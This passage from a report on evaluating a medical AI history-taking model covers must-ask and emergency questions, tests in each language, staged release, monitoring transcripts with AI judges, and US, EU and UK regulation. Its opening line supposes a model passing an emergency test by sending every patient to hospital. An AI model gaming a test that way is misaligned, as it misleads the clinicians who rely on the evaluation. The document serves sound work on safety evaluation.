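The claim about emergencies needs a limit on needless referrals, or a model could pass by sending everyone to hospital. It also needs a limit on delay. Once a patient reports a headache that peaked within a minute, the model should give urgent advice before asking about family history.

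Each language needs its own test because an average across languages can hide a serious failure in one of them. If 5% of the clinic's patients speak Spanish, a random sample would need about 6,000 consultations to include 299 in Spanish, so it is better to recruit Spanish speakers deliberately. Reviewers should also check that each question means the same thing in both languages. A patient asked whether a headache was "sudden" may take the word to mean "unexpected", so it is clearer to ask how long the headache took to reach its worst.

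### Release in stages

The clinic can release the model in stages and decide beforehand what result is needed to move to the next stage. Testing starts with simulated patients and actors, then moves to a small pilot with live supervision. Brodeur and colleagues started with ten patients, then paused recruitment while staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts.

During the supervised stage, some doctors could take their own short history before reading the model's transcript. Comparing the two would show which important facts the model missed and which only the model found. If the results are good, doctors could stop watching conversations live and review them afterwards, as in the g-AMIE study. This evidence would not justify letting the model advise patients without review, which is a different use and needs its own safety case.

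After release, software can check every transcript for the must-ask questions. In Fox and colleagues' study, AI judges detected omissions better when they checked for specific facts than when they looked for anything missing. This suggests that "Did the model ask how long the headache took to reach its worst?" is a better instruction for the software than "Is this history complete?"

The clinic would have to adjust such a monitor on its own transcripts. When Fox and colleagues moved one fact-checking system from their test set to real AI-written notes, it detected omissions in 51.7% of the affected notes, up from 24.6%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 2.7% to 22.4%. Staff may start to ignore a monitor that wrongly flags more than a fifth of good records.

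Monitoring should also include patients whose transcripts looked fine. The clinic could review everyone who is unexpectedly admitted to hospital or returns within 14 days, as Singh and colleagues did in their study of diagnostic errors. If the model missed a red flag, the clinic should stop using it for that complaint until the developer finds the cause.

A clinic needs new evidence when the model changes. AMIE's underlying model changed after 50 conversations, and 50 conversations without a stop are still compatible with a stop rate of up to 5.8%. Earlier results remain relevant if the change is small, but the clinic should at least repeat the must-ask and emergency tests before patients use the new version.

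### What regulators require

As of December 2026, American rules for this kind of system are still unsettled. In August, the FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the US, issued a non-binding discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments with competing advice.

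The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the paper's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be. This would sensibly separate a public chatbot from one that prepares notes for a doctor. But evaluators could miss poor questioning if they looked only for incorrect outputs. In the headache example, the advice to rest at home is reasonable for the migraine the transcript describes. Evaluators should count a missing must-ask question as a failure even when the advice fits the transcript.

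Another idea is to assess such devices by "competency". If competency means roughly what it means for doctors, it should include history-taking. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from US device regulation if it advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients. Even for professionals, this review is weak protection against unasked questions. A doctor can see that the model suggested migraine because light hurts the patient's eyes, but that explanation doesn't show that nobody asked about the headache's onset.

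The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence for a device's intended use and to monitor the device after sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs review by an outside body. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for such devices, including risk management and oversight by people who are able to recognise their own tendency to rely too much on the system. As adopted, these duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027.

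In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software as a device. The NHS in England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Both involve a hazard log and a safety case, where evidence about how well a model questions patients fits naturally. For example, "the model fails to ask about a red flag" can be an entry in the log, with a cause, a safeguard and a test result.

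These NHS standards and the two EU laws are general rules with no separate test for history-taking, so a manufacturer could try to meet them with evidence about overall diagnostic accuracy. A regulator could close this gap without a new law by stating in guidance that missing a must-ask question is a hazard and that manufacturers must report how often it happens.

It is also unclear who should produce the evidence. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that American healthcare providers want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate them. This is reasonable for the model's questions, since a developer can find out from a few dozen transcripts that a model skips one question in ten, while a doctor with a few minutes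 for each patient can't. But the developer doesn't control whether the transcript reaches the doctor in time or whether the doctor has time to ask the missing questions, so the health service has to test those parts itself.
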